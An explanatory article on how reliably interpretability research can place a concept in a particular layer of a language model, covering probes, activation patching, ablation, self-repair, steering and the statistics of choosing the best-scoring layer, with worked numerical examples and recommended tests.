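# How stable are claims that a concept lives in a particular layer of a language model

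## What a claim about a layer says, and how layers are scanned

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside such a network, and their papers often report that a concept is found at a particular depth, for example that the model represents truth at layer 14 or stores facts about places in its early layers. Engineers use these findings to decide which layer to read when they monitor a model, and which to edit or steer when they want to change its behaviour, so it matters whether the layer stays the same on new data or in a new model. But "the concept lives in layer k" has at least five meanings, and each can be true of a different layer of the same model.

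### Layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs from hundreds of entries in small models to tens of thousands in the largest. A stack of layers then updates these vectors one after another. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron, a small network of its own) works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it:

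h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is a token's vector after layer l, a(l) is the output of that layer's attention part, and m(l) is the output of its MLP part. The running vector h is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers "read" from it by multiplying it with their weights and "write" to it by addition. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

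The vector after layer 20, h(20), is the original token vector plus the outputs of the first twenty layers, so whatever layer 3 added is still part of the sum unless a later layer has subtracted it. A concept that is readable after layer 10 will therefore usually be readable after layers 11 and 12, and a scan tends to produce similar scores across many consecutive layers.

Later layers do remove some of what earlier layers wrote. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons do this, and Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found it on a large scale in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They compared the outputs of neighbouring layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, the outputs pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity near −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite, 0 unrelated). For two outputs of equal length, −0.2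 means that the later layer removes a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. The cancellation is uneven, though. Along some directions the later layer removes all of what the earlier one wrote, so a concept lying along those directions could be readable after one layer and gone after the next.

### Five readings of one sentence

A paper that places a concept in layer k may mean any of these:

- **First readable:** k is the earliest layer after which a classifier can recover the concept from the residual stream.
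- **Most readable:** the classifier does best after layer k.
- **Written:** layer k adds the concept to the stream.
- **Used:** the model's answer depends on what layer k does with the concept.
- **Best changed:** an intervention at layer k alters the model's behaviour more than the same intervention elsewhere.

### Probes and separation scores

Researchers test the two claims about readability with probes. They collect texts with labels (French or English, true or false), run the model on them and record the residual stream after every layer. For each layer, they train a small classifier, usually a linear one, and measure its accuracy on texts not used in training. The concept is first readable at the earliest layer where accuracy passes a threshold, and most readable at the layer where accuracy is highest. A class-separation score can be used instead of probe accuracy, and it doesn't require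 training a classifier. One common version, Cohen's d, is the distance between the two classes' average activations along some direction, divided by the spread within the classes.

Both methods show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an extreme case, in which a probe for the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences scored above chance on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about sentiment. A network with random weights still preserves some information about which words are in its input, and a probe can detect it.

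In trained models too, the layers where a probe can read a property can differ from those where intervening on it has an effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, a probe had perfect accuracy at all 32 layers, but intervening on the same property had by far its clearest effect around layer 5. A probe scan could not have singled out that layer, because accuracy was the same at every layer. The paper also reports the reverse case in a model called BAGEL, where the property was readable only at certain depths and pushing along a single direction there had no effect.

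Reporting only the best layer can also hide how scores vary across layers. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) computed separation scores for seven concepts in 35 models and often found several peaks.

### Patching and ablation

To find out where a concept enters the stream, researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one layer's output with the saved version, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every layer gives a scan. The scan traces only what differs between the prompts, which here is the landmark, so it picks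 out layers that process the landmark rather than those that process English or locations in general.

The direction of the copy also matters. Copying from an intact prompt into a corrupted one, called denoising, tests whether a layer is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying the other way, called noising, tests whether the layer is necessary. Suppose two layers each write the concept and either one is enough. Denoising finds both layers, but noising finds neither, because when the researcher corrupts one, the other still works. If the answer requires both layers, the results are reversed.

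To test whether layer k *writes* a concept, the researcher must patch only that layer's own output, a(k) + m(k). Patching the whole residual stream after layer k copies everything that layers 1 to k have added, so it shows only that the concept is present by that point. Even the narrower patch can mislead, because the copied output comes from a run in which all the earlier layers processed the intact prompt. Patching a late layer alone can therefore restore the answer even if that layer only passes on a result computed earlier.

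Ablation tests use. The researcher replaces a layer's output with zeros, with its average over a dataset, or with its output on some other prompt, and measures how far the logit of the correct answer falls. A large fall means that the answer depended on the layer. It does not show that the *concept* was the reason, since a layer does many jobs at once and ablation stops all of them. A finer version removes a single direction from the stream. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, does this for the direction that separates two languages:

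h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d

where d is the direction, with length 1, and μ is the average activation at that layer. Everything at right angles to d stays as it was.

### Self-repair

A small fall after an ablation is harder to interpret than a large one, because later layers can compensate for the missing one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model one at a time while it completed 1,209 factual prompts. For most layers, ablation lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution to it. They had expected it to fall by at least that much, since ablating a layer might also disrupt the layers that follow. In one example, when they removed the attention output of layer 18, the attention output of layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less.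 For middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a numerical example for a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention part. The head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2 because the rest of the network repairs the other 0.3. Ranking heads by the effect of ablation would therefore place this one below a head that contributes only 0.3 but gets no repair. Across several model families, Rushing and Nanda found that repair was partial and very uneven, and on some prompts it exceeded the head's original contribution.

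The cause of self-repair is still disputed. Rushing and Nanda traced perhaps 30% of it to a rescaling step before the output, which has nothing to do with backup, and doubted that one mechanism could explain the rest. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that one mechanism does, with a later component opposing the earlier one even when nothing has been deleted. If the first adds 1 to the logit and the second subtracts 0.7 in response, deleting the first removes both effects, so the total falls by only 0.3. When they gradually varied the strength of the early signal in four models, 68 of 81 later components responded in proportion to it, most of them by opposing it. Their main task was judging statements true or false, so the account may not cover every case of self-repair. Under either explanation, a weak ablation score is poor evidence that a layer does not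 matter, and a denoising scan is a sensible check.

### Steering and editing

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model is running. Srivastav uses h′ = h + αΔd, where Δ is the average distance between texts in the two languages along the direction d, and α sets the strength. The score is the change in the output. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, steering towards Chinese raised the share of Chinese characters to 0.994, whereas a random vector of the same length gave 0.027. Without that control, researchers could mistake general disruption for an effect of the concept. The best layers also depended on the target language. Steering from English to Chinese worked best at layers 17 to 23, while steering from Chinese to English worked over a much wider range.

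Editing instead changes a layer's weights permanently. Both methods identify layers where intervening works well, but these may not be the layers where the model normally processes the concept. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that knowing where a fact is located is almost no help in predicting which layer is best to edit.

Many papers nevertheless use probe accuracy to choose which layer to steer. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this practice on emotions in three models that handle text, sound and images. The best layer for probing and the best for steering were 7, 10 and 9 layers apart. The paper's headline figure is a 26-fold difference in effect, but it compares steering at four layers with steering at one. Between single layers, the difference in Qwen2.5-Omni is about sevenfold (0.152 at layer 18,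 0.021 at layer 27), based on 30 prompts and with overlapping confidence intervals. The probe had also reached 95% of its maximum by layer 20, where steering peaked, so part of the seven-layer gap arises because the probe curve is nearly flat around its maximum. In MiniCPM-o, steering towards joy at four layers had no detectable effect, so the steering peak reported for that model is weak evidence.

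The split is not universal either. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compares two diffusion language models, which generate text by refining a whole passage in several steps. In MDLM, probe accuracy peaked at layer 8 and steering worked best at layers 5 to 7. SEDD has the same architecture but a different training objective, and steering it worked better at layers 8 to 10. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at a single layer chosen with probes did not change the model's behaviour. The effect was visible at that layer but faded within a few more, which the paper attributes to self-repair. Steering a range of layers carried the effect through to the output.

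### An invented six-layer example

A hypothetical six-layer model answers "yes" when a text mentions an animal. Layer 2 writes a signal of 0.3 units into the residual stream, and layer 3 adds 2.0 more. Layer 4 is a backup that makes up 70% of the shortfall if the text mentions an animal and the signal is below 2.3. Layers 5 and 6 turn the signal into the answer "yes", and layer 5 also strengthens the signal. The steering vector's length is a fixed fraction of the residual stream's length, which grows with depth. In the table, separation is in standard deviations, and the last three columns are percentages of the normal difference in the "yes" logit between texts with and without an animal.

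| Layer | Probe accuracy | Class separation | Restored by patching | Lost by ablation | Gained by steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.0 | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| 2 | 77% | 1.5 | 13% | 4% | 26% |
| 3 | 95% | 3.3 | **87%** | 26% | 33% |
| 4 | 95% | 3.3 | 0% | 0% | **43%** |
| 5 | **97%** | **3.7** | 49% | 49% | 29% |
| 6 | 93% | 3.0 | 66% | **66%** | 0% |

With a threshold of 75%, the concept is first readable at layer 2. It is written at layer 3, best changed at layer 4, most readable at layer 5 and used at layer 6. Five papers could each report a different one of these layers without contradicting each other.

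Self-repair hides much of layer 3's effect in the ablation scan. Removing layer 3 cuts the signal to 0.3, but layer 4 then adds 1.4, so the model loses 26% of its answer instead of the 87% it would lose with no backup. Layer 4 scores zero under both patching and ablation because it does nothing until layer 3 fails. The 66% for patching layer 6 is misleading for the reason described earlier. That layer restores the answer because it writes "yes", but it adds nothing to the concept. The probe results are also weak evidence for layer 5. With 100 test texts, each of the high accuracies has a standard error of about two percentage points, so layers 3 to 6 could easily change places in a second sample.

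Different methods can similarly point to different layers in real models. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 XL a prompt about the location of the Space Needle. When they converted the residual stream into logits, "Seattle" was among the ten likeliest tokens as early as layer 3, but causal tracing, a form of patching, pointed to layer 18.

### Four ways to repeat a claim

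Once a claim has a definite reading, a researcher can check it by repeating the same scan under changed conditions.

The easiest thing to change is the data, by using new texts for the same concept with different wording or from a different source. If the identified layer changes, the first result depended partly on the texts. For instance, Srivastav found that the best regions for steering varied with the language pair.

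Another seed means a second model trained by the same recipe but with different random starting weights, a different order of training data, or both. Training a second model takes a lot of compute. It is easy to confuse with retraining the probe from a new seed, which tests only the probe.

Another checkpoint is the same model saved earlier or later in training. Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent cancellation between neighbouring layers of OLMo 7B after 5% of its training, but it had begun to appear by 21%. The layers being scanned therefore interact differently at the two checkpoints.

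Models from different families have different developers, designs and data, so their layer numbers don't correspond. Researchers instead compare relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. In the three models Wang and colleagues studied, the probe peaks were at relative depths of 1.00, 0.81 and 0.29, a range of 0.71, and the steering peaks were at 0.74, 0.48 and 0.54.

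## How choosing the best of many layers inflates the result

A scan of a 32-layer model produces 32 scores, and a paper usually reports the highest. Even if every layer were equally good, one would score highest by chance. A researcher who reports that layer can make three mistakes, and correcting one doesn't correct the others. The researcher can report a signal that isn't there, overstate how strong the signal is at the chosen layer, or overstate how precisely the scan has located it.

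### A signal where there is none

Suppose a model doesn't represent a concept at all. A researcher tests each layer separately and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, so each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the 32 tests are independent, the chance that all of them find nothing is 0.95³², or about 0.19. The chance of at least one false positive, known as the family-wise error, is therefore

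1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 32 layers, each layer's p-value must be at most 0.05/32, or about 0.0016, which keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% or less.

The tests are far from independent. Most of the information in earlier layers carries over to later ones, and researchers normally score every layer on the same test items, so if the probe at layer 12 misclassifies a sentence, the probe at layer 13 probably will too. If the errors of any two layers correlate at 0.9, the family-wise error of 32 one-sided tests is about 15% rather than 81%. That is still three times the intended rate, but the correlation makes the Bonferroni threshold stricter than necessary.

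The best-known demonstration of this mistake comes from brain imaging. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An MRI analysis divides the image into small cubes (voxels) and tests each one for a change in signal. A typical volume has 130,000 voxels, so even at a threshold of 0.001, about 130 would look active by chance. The full paper, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, reports an active cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column. Both disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of tests, even when they allowed a 25% error rate. They also warned that the Bonferroni correction is too strict for voxels, because neighbouring voxels are correlated, as neighbouring layers are.

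*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on the random-weight network described earlier, a version of BERT, an early language model. Using the same 300 film-review sentences, it finds the main directions in which activations vary at each layer. It then tests every combination of layer and direction for a correlation with sentiment, at a significance threshold of 0.05 and deliberately without correcting for the number of tests. Several combinations pass, but the correlations are weak, and according to the paper, a standard correction would probably remove them. The result is a good reason to distrust uncorrected scans, but it doesn't show how many published layer claims have this fault.

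### A score that is too high

Now suppose that the signal is real and that all 32 layers have a true accuracy of 0.80. With 200 test items, the standard error of each measured accuracy is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) ≈ 0.028

Some layers will score 0.77 by bad luck and others 0.83 by good luck. The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.07 standard errors above the mean. A researcher who reports the peak will therefore report, on average,

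0.80 + 2.07 × 0.028 ≈ 0.86

These six extra points come from the winner's curse. When a researcher picks the candidate with the highest score, that score is biased upward. With 2,000 test items, the bias would be under two points.

Correlation between the layers' errors also shrinks the inflation. If the errors correlate at 0.9, nine tenths of their variance is shared and moves the whole curve up or down. Only the remaining tenth can lift one layer above another. Its standard deviation is √0.1 × 0.028, or about 0.009, so the inflation is 2.07 × 0.009, or about two points.

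The bias also depends on how close the layers' true accuracies are. If one layer had a true accuracy of 0.95 and the rest 0.80, it would score highest nearly every time, and its score would hardly be inflated. The inflation is largest, and the choice of layer least meaningful, when many layers have about the same true accuracy, as they often do in transformers.

Inflation of two or six points may not matter if the claim is only that a probe works, but it matters more in comparisons. A paper that finds a middle layer better than the last one compares the highest of many scores with a single unselected score, so even if all the layers are equally good, the middle layer will appear to lead by the full amount of the inflation. Comparisons between models with different numbers of layers have a similar problem, because with independent errors and 200 items, the best of 80 layers gains about two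 points more from luck than the best of 12.

Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the layer on one set of data and scoring it on another. Using the same data for both is called circular analysis, or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* lists this mistake and describes it as recycling data, first to characterise what will be tested and then to test it.

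Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues showed in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* how much selecting with the test data can inflate accuracy. They used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They first selected promising voxels using all the data, then divided the data into training and test halves and tried to decode the object's category and the person's task. Accuracy was above 90% for both. But the same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers, because the test half had already helped to pick the voxels. When they selected voxels without the test data, accuracy fell to chance for both the random numbers and the task. Accuracy for the object category fell to about 75% but remained significant.

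Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%). They didn't conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong.

Choosing one layer out of 32 inflates the result much less than choosing a set of voxels out of thousands. If a model contains no signal and a probe has a 50% chance of being right on each of 200 items, the best of 32 independent layers will score about 57% on average. The most direct measurement of this effect in neural networks comes from models of EEG, the electrical activity recorded at the scalp. It isn't evidence about language models, but the procedure for choosing a layer is the same. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) trained probes at successive stages of six EEG models. They tested each model on three datasets,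 with both trained and random weights, which gave 36 cases. In each case they chose one layer by its test score and another by its score on separate validation data, then compared the two layers' test scores.

Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the peak by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of the 36 cases, the layer chosen on test data beat the output layer, but the layer chosen on validation data fell more than 0.01 short of it. In 11 cases, an intermediate layer kept a genuine lead over the output layer. The largest of these leads was 0.202, but the same model with random weights had a lead of 0.183, so most of it came from the model's architecture rather than from training.

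The drop varies widely between datasets. It averages 0.075 on recordings for detecting Alzheimer's disease, where the test set has only 159 segments from four people, and 0.011 on a dataset of imagined movements with 2,600 test segments. This is the expected pattern, because chance affects scores more when the test set is small. But the overall average of 0.034 is probably too high as an estimate of the winner's curse alone. The drop can never be negative, since no layer can beat the best test score, and a layer chosen on noisy validation data may really be worse than the best one. In two of the datasets, the test recordings also come from different people, for whom a different layer may work best.

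In language models the inflation can be much smaller. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) trained probes for eleven properties of words, such as their last letter, in 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using 800 examples per property. Accuracy at the peak layer was only 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points higher than at a layer chosen on other data, depending on the property. This is roughly consistent with the arithmetic above. With 12 layers, 800 examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the inflation should be about 2.3 points if errors are independent and 0.7 if they correlate at 0.9. The study probed 12 layers in every model, whatever its depth, so deeper models had no extra chances to score high by luck.

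Choosing a layer on the test data can also make a probe look more robust than it is. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trains probes on medical facts in textbook wording and tests them on other styles of wording. It measures AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. When the researchers chose the best layer for each style, AUROC was on average 0.095 lower for the other styles than for textbook wording. The gap was 0.160 when they chose a layer using only textbook data, as they would have to if they had no data from the other styles. A single layer chosen for its average over all the styles gave nearly the same gap as choosing one per style, so the smaller gap came mainly from using the new styles to choose the layer, and noise in the individual scores explains little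 of it.

Avoiding this problem takes little extra work. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scans all 32 layers of a model using five-fold cross-validation on the training data alone, and chooses a layer before using any evaluation set.

### A location that is too exact

Testing layer 17 on new data gives an unbiased score for that layer, but it doesn't show that layer 17 is better than layer 16 or 21. When all 32 layers are equally good, each has a 1 in 32 chance of scoring highest in the scan. Correlated errors reduce the inflation but don't change those odds.

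A layer is more likely to have the highest measured score if it is truly better than the others. Correlation between the layers' scores also helps, because luck that all layers share cancels out when a researcher compares them. The table continues the example of 32 layers and 200 test items, and its percentages show how often the truly better layer has the highest measured score when the other 31 tie at a true score of 0.80.

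| True lead of the best layer | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% |
| 1 point | 6% | 20% |
| 2 points | 11% | 57% |
| 5 points | 40% | over 99% |

With highly correlated errors, a scan can reliably find a layer that is five points ahead, but if the lead is one point, it picks the wrong layer four times out of five. Reporting a confidence set, a list of all the layers that could still be the best, helps readers distinguish these cases, which they can't do from the peak layer's number alone.

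### Scanning more than layers

Layers are rarely the only thing a researcher varies. A probe can read the last token of a prompt, the last token of its subject or an average over all tokens. It can read the residual stream, the attention output or the MLP output, and it can be linear or nonlinear. With 32 layers, that makes

32 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 576 candidates

Trying two metrics doubles the number of tests to 1,152. At a threshold of 0.05, 576 tests on pure noise would produce about 29 false positives. The winner's curse grows more slowly than the number of tests. If all 576 candidates have a true accuracy of 0.80 and independent errors, the expected best score on 200 items is 0.89, compared with 0.86 for 32 candidates. If a paper describes only the final scan, after the token position and probe type were chosen, a reader would correct for 32 tests when the researcher had run 576.

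The same applies to interventions. If a researcher scans many components and picks the one that looks best, an ordinary confidence interval for its effect is too optimistic (Asiaee 2026, *Certified Interventional Fidelity*). Asiaee recommends reporting a Bonferroni-corrected interval alongside the plain estimate.

Wide searches can also hide real effects. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) tests up to 192 combinations of layer and activation stream. For one measure, it accounts for the search by picking the highest score afresh each time it shuffles the labels. For its probes, it instead applies a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. The shuffling test can't produce a p-value below a certain minimum, and under this correction at least 31 of the 192 combinations must reach that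 minimum before any counts as significant. A real effect confined to three or four layers therefore couldn't reach significance.

Choices of method add another kind of uncertainty. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured it for one behaviour of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. The model completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, and the right answer is "Mary". Automated tools can search for the circuit behind such an answer, meaning the connections between attention heads and MLPs that produce it. Mahale varied seven choices in this search, such as how to ablate a component and how to score a circuit, using only options from published implementations. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit. The circuit's components were mainly in early layers in 47.9% of these cases, in late layers in 43.6% and in middle layers in 8.5%.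 Two of these 7,561 combinations picked at random would disagree about which group of layers it was 57% of the time.

The nearly even split partly reflects which circuits entered the count. More than half of the combinations dropped out because no circuit met the required score, and 52% of those that remained came from one of the four scoring metrics. Circuit size matters even more. The published counts imply that all circuits with 5,000 or more connections were in the early group and made up about three quarters of it. About two thirds of the smaller circuits were mainly in late layers.

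Even when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs disagreed about whether the location was early, middle or late. Random circuits of matching size disagreed 38% of the time, so the search does better than random selection, but not well enough to settle the location. Drawing a different sample of prompts barely affected how often the conclusions changed, which suggests that a larger test set wouldn't have helped. The study covers one model and one task, and it examines circuits rather than probes, so its percentages don't apply directly to layer scans.

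### When the signal is strong

Many claims that a concept is present can hold up even after correcting for the choice of the best layer. With 200 test items and a 50% chance of guessing right, a probe at a single layer needs an accuracy of about 0.56 to pass a one-sided test at 0.05. Correcting for 32 layers raises the required accuracy to about 0.60. The Chameleon-7B probe described earlier, which scored perfectly at all 32 layers, would pass any reasonable correction. Results like this still leave doubt about where the concept is and what the score means.

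A near-perfect score can make the location harder to find. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, tested probes for gender and other attributes on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", and AUROC was about 1.0 throughout. Under their model, if two classes are *s* standard deviations apart, the highest possible AUROC is

Φ(*s*/√2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x*. At *s* = 4 this is already 0.998, and the separations that Hai and Li measured were between about 8 and 40. A layer with a separation of 8 and another with a separation of 40 would therefore both score 1.0, and a scan couldn't rank them. On realistic text, where many sentences give no clue to the attribute, AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.75. Harder test items leave room for layers to differ, but they also bring back the noise that makes peaks unreliable.

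Accuracy can be nearly the same across many layers even when it is below the ceiling. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a prompt will make a 70-billion-parameter model misbehave in its answer. At every layer from the fourth onward, the probe does better than it does in a test with shuffled labels, so the probes are clearly detecting a real signal. But accuracy stays between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, so the peak of 0.866 is weak evidence about which of those layers matters.

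As a control in the same experiment, the researchers trained an identical probe on a one-billion-parameter model that never gave such answers, and it still reached an accuracy of 0.72. The prompts that lead the large model to give such answers are more ambiguous than the others, and a small model represents that ambiguity too. The control leaves about 14 points of accuracy unexplained, and some of those may only reflect the larger model's more detailed representation of the prompt.

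Another such control is to compare the model with random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares a trained BERT with 100 copies with random weights. When the probe predicts sentiment, every layer of the trained model easily beats guessing, but none is statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the later layers trend toward beating them. When the probe predicts parts of speech, it finds some information in every layer, much of it already present in the token vectors that enter the first layer, but only the middle layers do detectably better than the random copies.

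## How to test a peak and state how precisely it is known

A few hundred test items are often enough to show that some layer of a model carries a signal, but showing that layer 14 carries more of it than layer 12 can take thousands. The two claims need different tests, but both depend on decisions a researcher makes before running the scan.

### Fix the question before scanning

The researcher first writes down which of the five readings of the claim the scan will test. They then list every candidate, including settings tried and then dropped, because all of them count in the later tests. It also helps to decide early how large a gap between layers would matter in practice, and what counts as one independent observation (for example, a single sentence or a template that produced twenty sentences).

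In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) used such a plan for a follow-up experiment but not for their main one. They added a vector to a model's activations at one of nine sentences, then trained a probe at a later layer to identify that sentence. For the main experiment, on the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo 3, they disclose that they chose layer 24 after looking at results for many settings. For the follow-up, on networks with random weights, they fixed eight tests in advance, so readers know how many chances there were for a false positive.

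### Train, choose and score on different data

A probe scan uses data to train the probes, choose a layer and score that layer. A researcher with plenty of labelled texts can divide them into three parts, one for each purpose.

When texts are scarce, nested cross-validation lets a researcher use all of them for training, choosing a layer and scoring, without scoring any probe on texts used to train or choose it. The researcher divides the texts into, say, five parts and sets one aside. They use cross-validation within the other four to choose the layer and the probe's settings, then train the chosen probe on all four and score it on the fifth. They repeat this with each part set aside in turn.

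The average of the five scores estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer. It doesn't estimate how well any one layer works, since the five rounds may choose different layers. If they do, the peak's location may be unreliable. Even if they all choose the same layer, this is weaker evidence for that location than it looks, because any two rounds share three of their four training parts.

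Nested cross-validation prevents selection bias only for choices made in the inner round. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used the inner round to choose how strongly to penalise large probe weights, but picked the peak layer by comparing the outer scores. Its peak accuracy of 0.866 can therefore still be inflated, because it is the highest score from 20 layers.

For OLMo 3 before any training, Rubin and colleagues chose the layer on data from two seeds and scored it on data from the third, rotating through all three. They chose layer 60 all three times. The average accuracy was 30.5%, against 10.1% when they shuffled the labels. The seeds change the passages and the added vectors but not the model's weights, so the check covers new data but not a new training run. They also warn that error bars from this rotation don't represent three independent experiments, since each seed helps to choose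 the settings for the others.

A peak's score can drop sharply when the location is chosen on one part of the data and measured on the rest. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, searched 1,089 locations in the model Mistral-7B, most of them attention heads, for places where the distances between demographic groups match the distances between those groups' answers in real surveys. For groups defined by age and political party, the best head had a correlation of 0.74 with the survey distances, but heads chosen on part of the data reached only 0.59 to 0.63 on the rest. For race and religion, where Robbani calls the choice of head "a lottery", the correlation fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32.

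### Test whether any layer carries a signal

The maximum-statistic permutation test compares the best real score with the best scores that chance produces in the same scan:

1. Score every layer with the true labels and keep the highest score, T.
2. Shuffle the labels among the items, and use this one shuffled set at every layer.
3. Retrain the probe at every layer, repeating any other step that used the labels, such as choosing a penalty.
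4. Keep only the highest of the new scores.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 999 times.

The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled maxima at least as large as T) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If 12 of 999 shuffled maxima are at least T, p is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.013. The added ones count the true labelling as one of the possible arrangements, so p can never be zero.

The test compares a maximum with other maxima, so it needs no further correction for the number of layers. It also accounts for correlation between the layers' errors. In the earlier example with 200 test items and 32 layers, the Bonferroni correction raised the accuracy needed for significance from 0.56 to 0.60. If the errors correlate at 0.9, the maximum test requires only about 0.58. The researcher can also compare each layer's score with the shuffled maxima to get a corrected p-value for every layer, which gives a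 defensible answer to where a concept is first readable.

The candidates' scores need to be on a comparable scale. *GLOW* (2026) explains that when the same test is used in brain imaging, nearly all the maxima would otherwise come from the regions with the most freedom to fit noise. In a scan that mixes small and large probes, the researcher can take each candidate's score, subtract the mean of its shuffled scores and divide by their standard deviation before taking the maximum.

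When Robbani shuffled the group labels and took the highest correlation among 1,024 attention heads, its 95th percentile was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the type of group. A correlation of 0.4 could therefore be noise in a search this large, though it would look impressive at a head chosen in advance. With the real labels, the highest correlation exceeded the shuffled 95th percentile for all six types of group, with p-values from below 0.0005 to 0.0155.

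Bonferroni is simpler but requires very small p-values, and the number of shuffles limits how small they can be. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used 200 shuffles at each of its 20 layers, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/201, or about 0.005. Bonferroni would have required 0.0025, which no layer could have reached, even with a very strong signal. If each shuffle covered all the layers, keeping each shuffle's maximum across layers would have fixed the problem without extra computation.

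False-discovery-rate control, usually by the Benjamini–Hochberg method, limits the expected share of false positives among the layers that pass. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) uses it across layers. The method suits a claim such as "the concept is readable in most of the middle layers", but is less safe for a claim about one layer at the edge of that range. If 16 of 32 layers have tiny p-values, the next layer passes with a p-value of up to 17/32 × 0.05, or about 0.027, which is much more lenient than 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. A paper that names the earliest readable layer should use the maximum test instead.

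*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes a way to avoid retraining every probe for every shuffle of the labels. It applies to ridge regression, a linear probe whose predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. The researcher computes the matrix once, and each shuffle then takes a single multiplication. With 1,000 items per class and 2,048 dimensions, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds after a set-up of 6.5 seconds. Retraining from scratch would have taken an estimated 1.9 hours.

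Patching scans have no labels to shuffle, so the researcher flips signs. If patching a layer has no systematic effect, each measured effect is as likely to be positive as negative. The researcher flips the signs of the effects for a random set of prompts, uses the same flips at every layer and again keeps the maximum. Robbani did this for a patching scan of all 32 layers. When an ablation removes one direction, random directions at the same layer can serve as the comparison. *Refit the Probe* (2026) draws 500 of them.

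### Rule out simpler explanations

If a probe scores higher with the real labels than with shuffled ones, the activations contain information about the labels. That information might come from the wording of the texts or the architecture of the network, so the researcher also needs baselines.

| Baseline | What it can pick up | What a clear lead over it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same network with random weights | Word identity, word order and whatever the architecture passes along | Training added something |
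| Input embeddings, averaged over the text | Which words occur | The layers computed something |
| Text-only classifier | Length, punctuation, spelling, common phrases | The labels aren't just a matter of style |
| Control task with random labels | The probe's ability to memorise | The probe isn't only learning by heart |

In the experiment by Rubin and colleagues, the probe at layer 24 identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time after the model had trained on 8.4 billion tokens. Before training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, against 11.3% with shuffled labels. If the trained model had been compared only with chance, training would have seemed to explain an ability that came partly from the architecture. Comparison with an untrained model also matters for probes of truth, where random networks can score above chance too.

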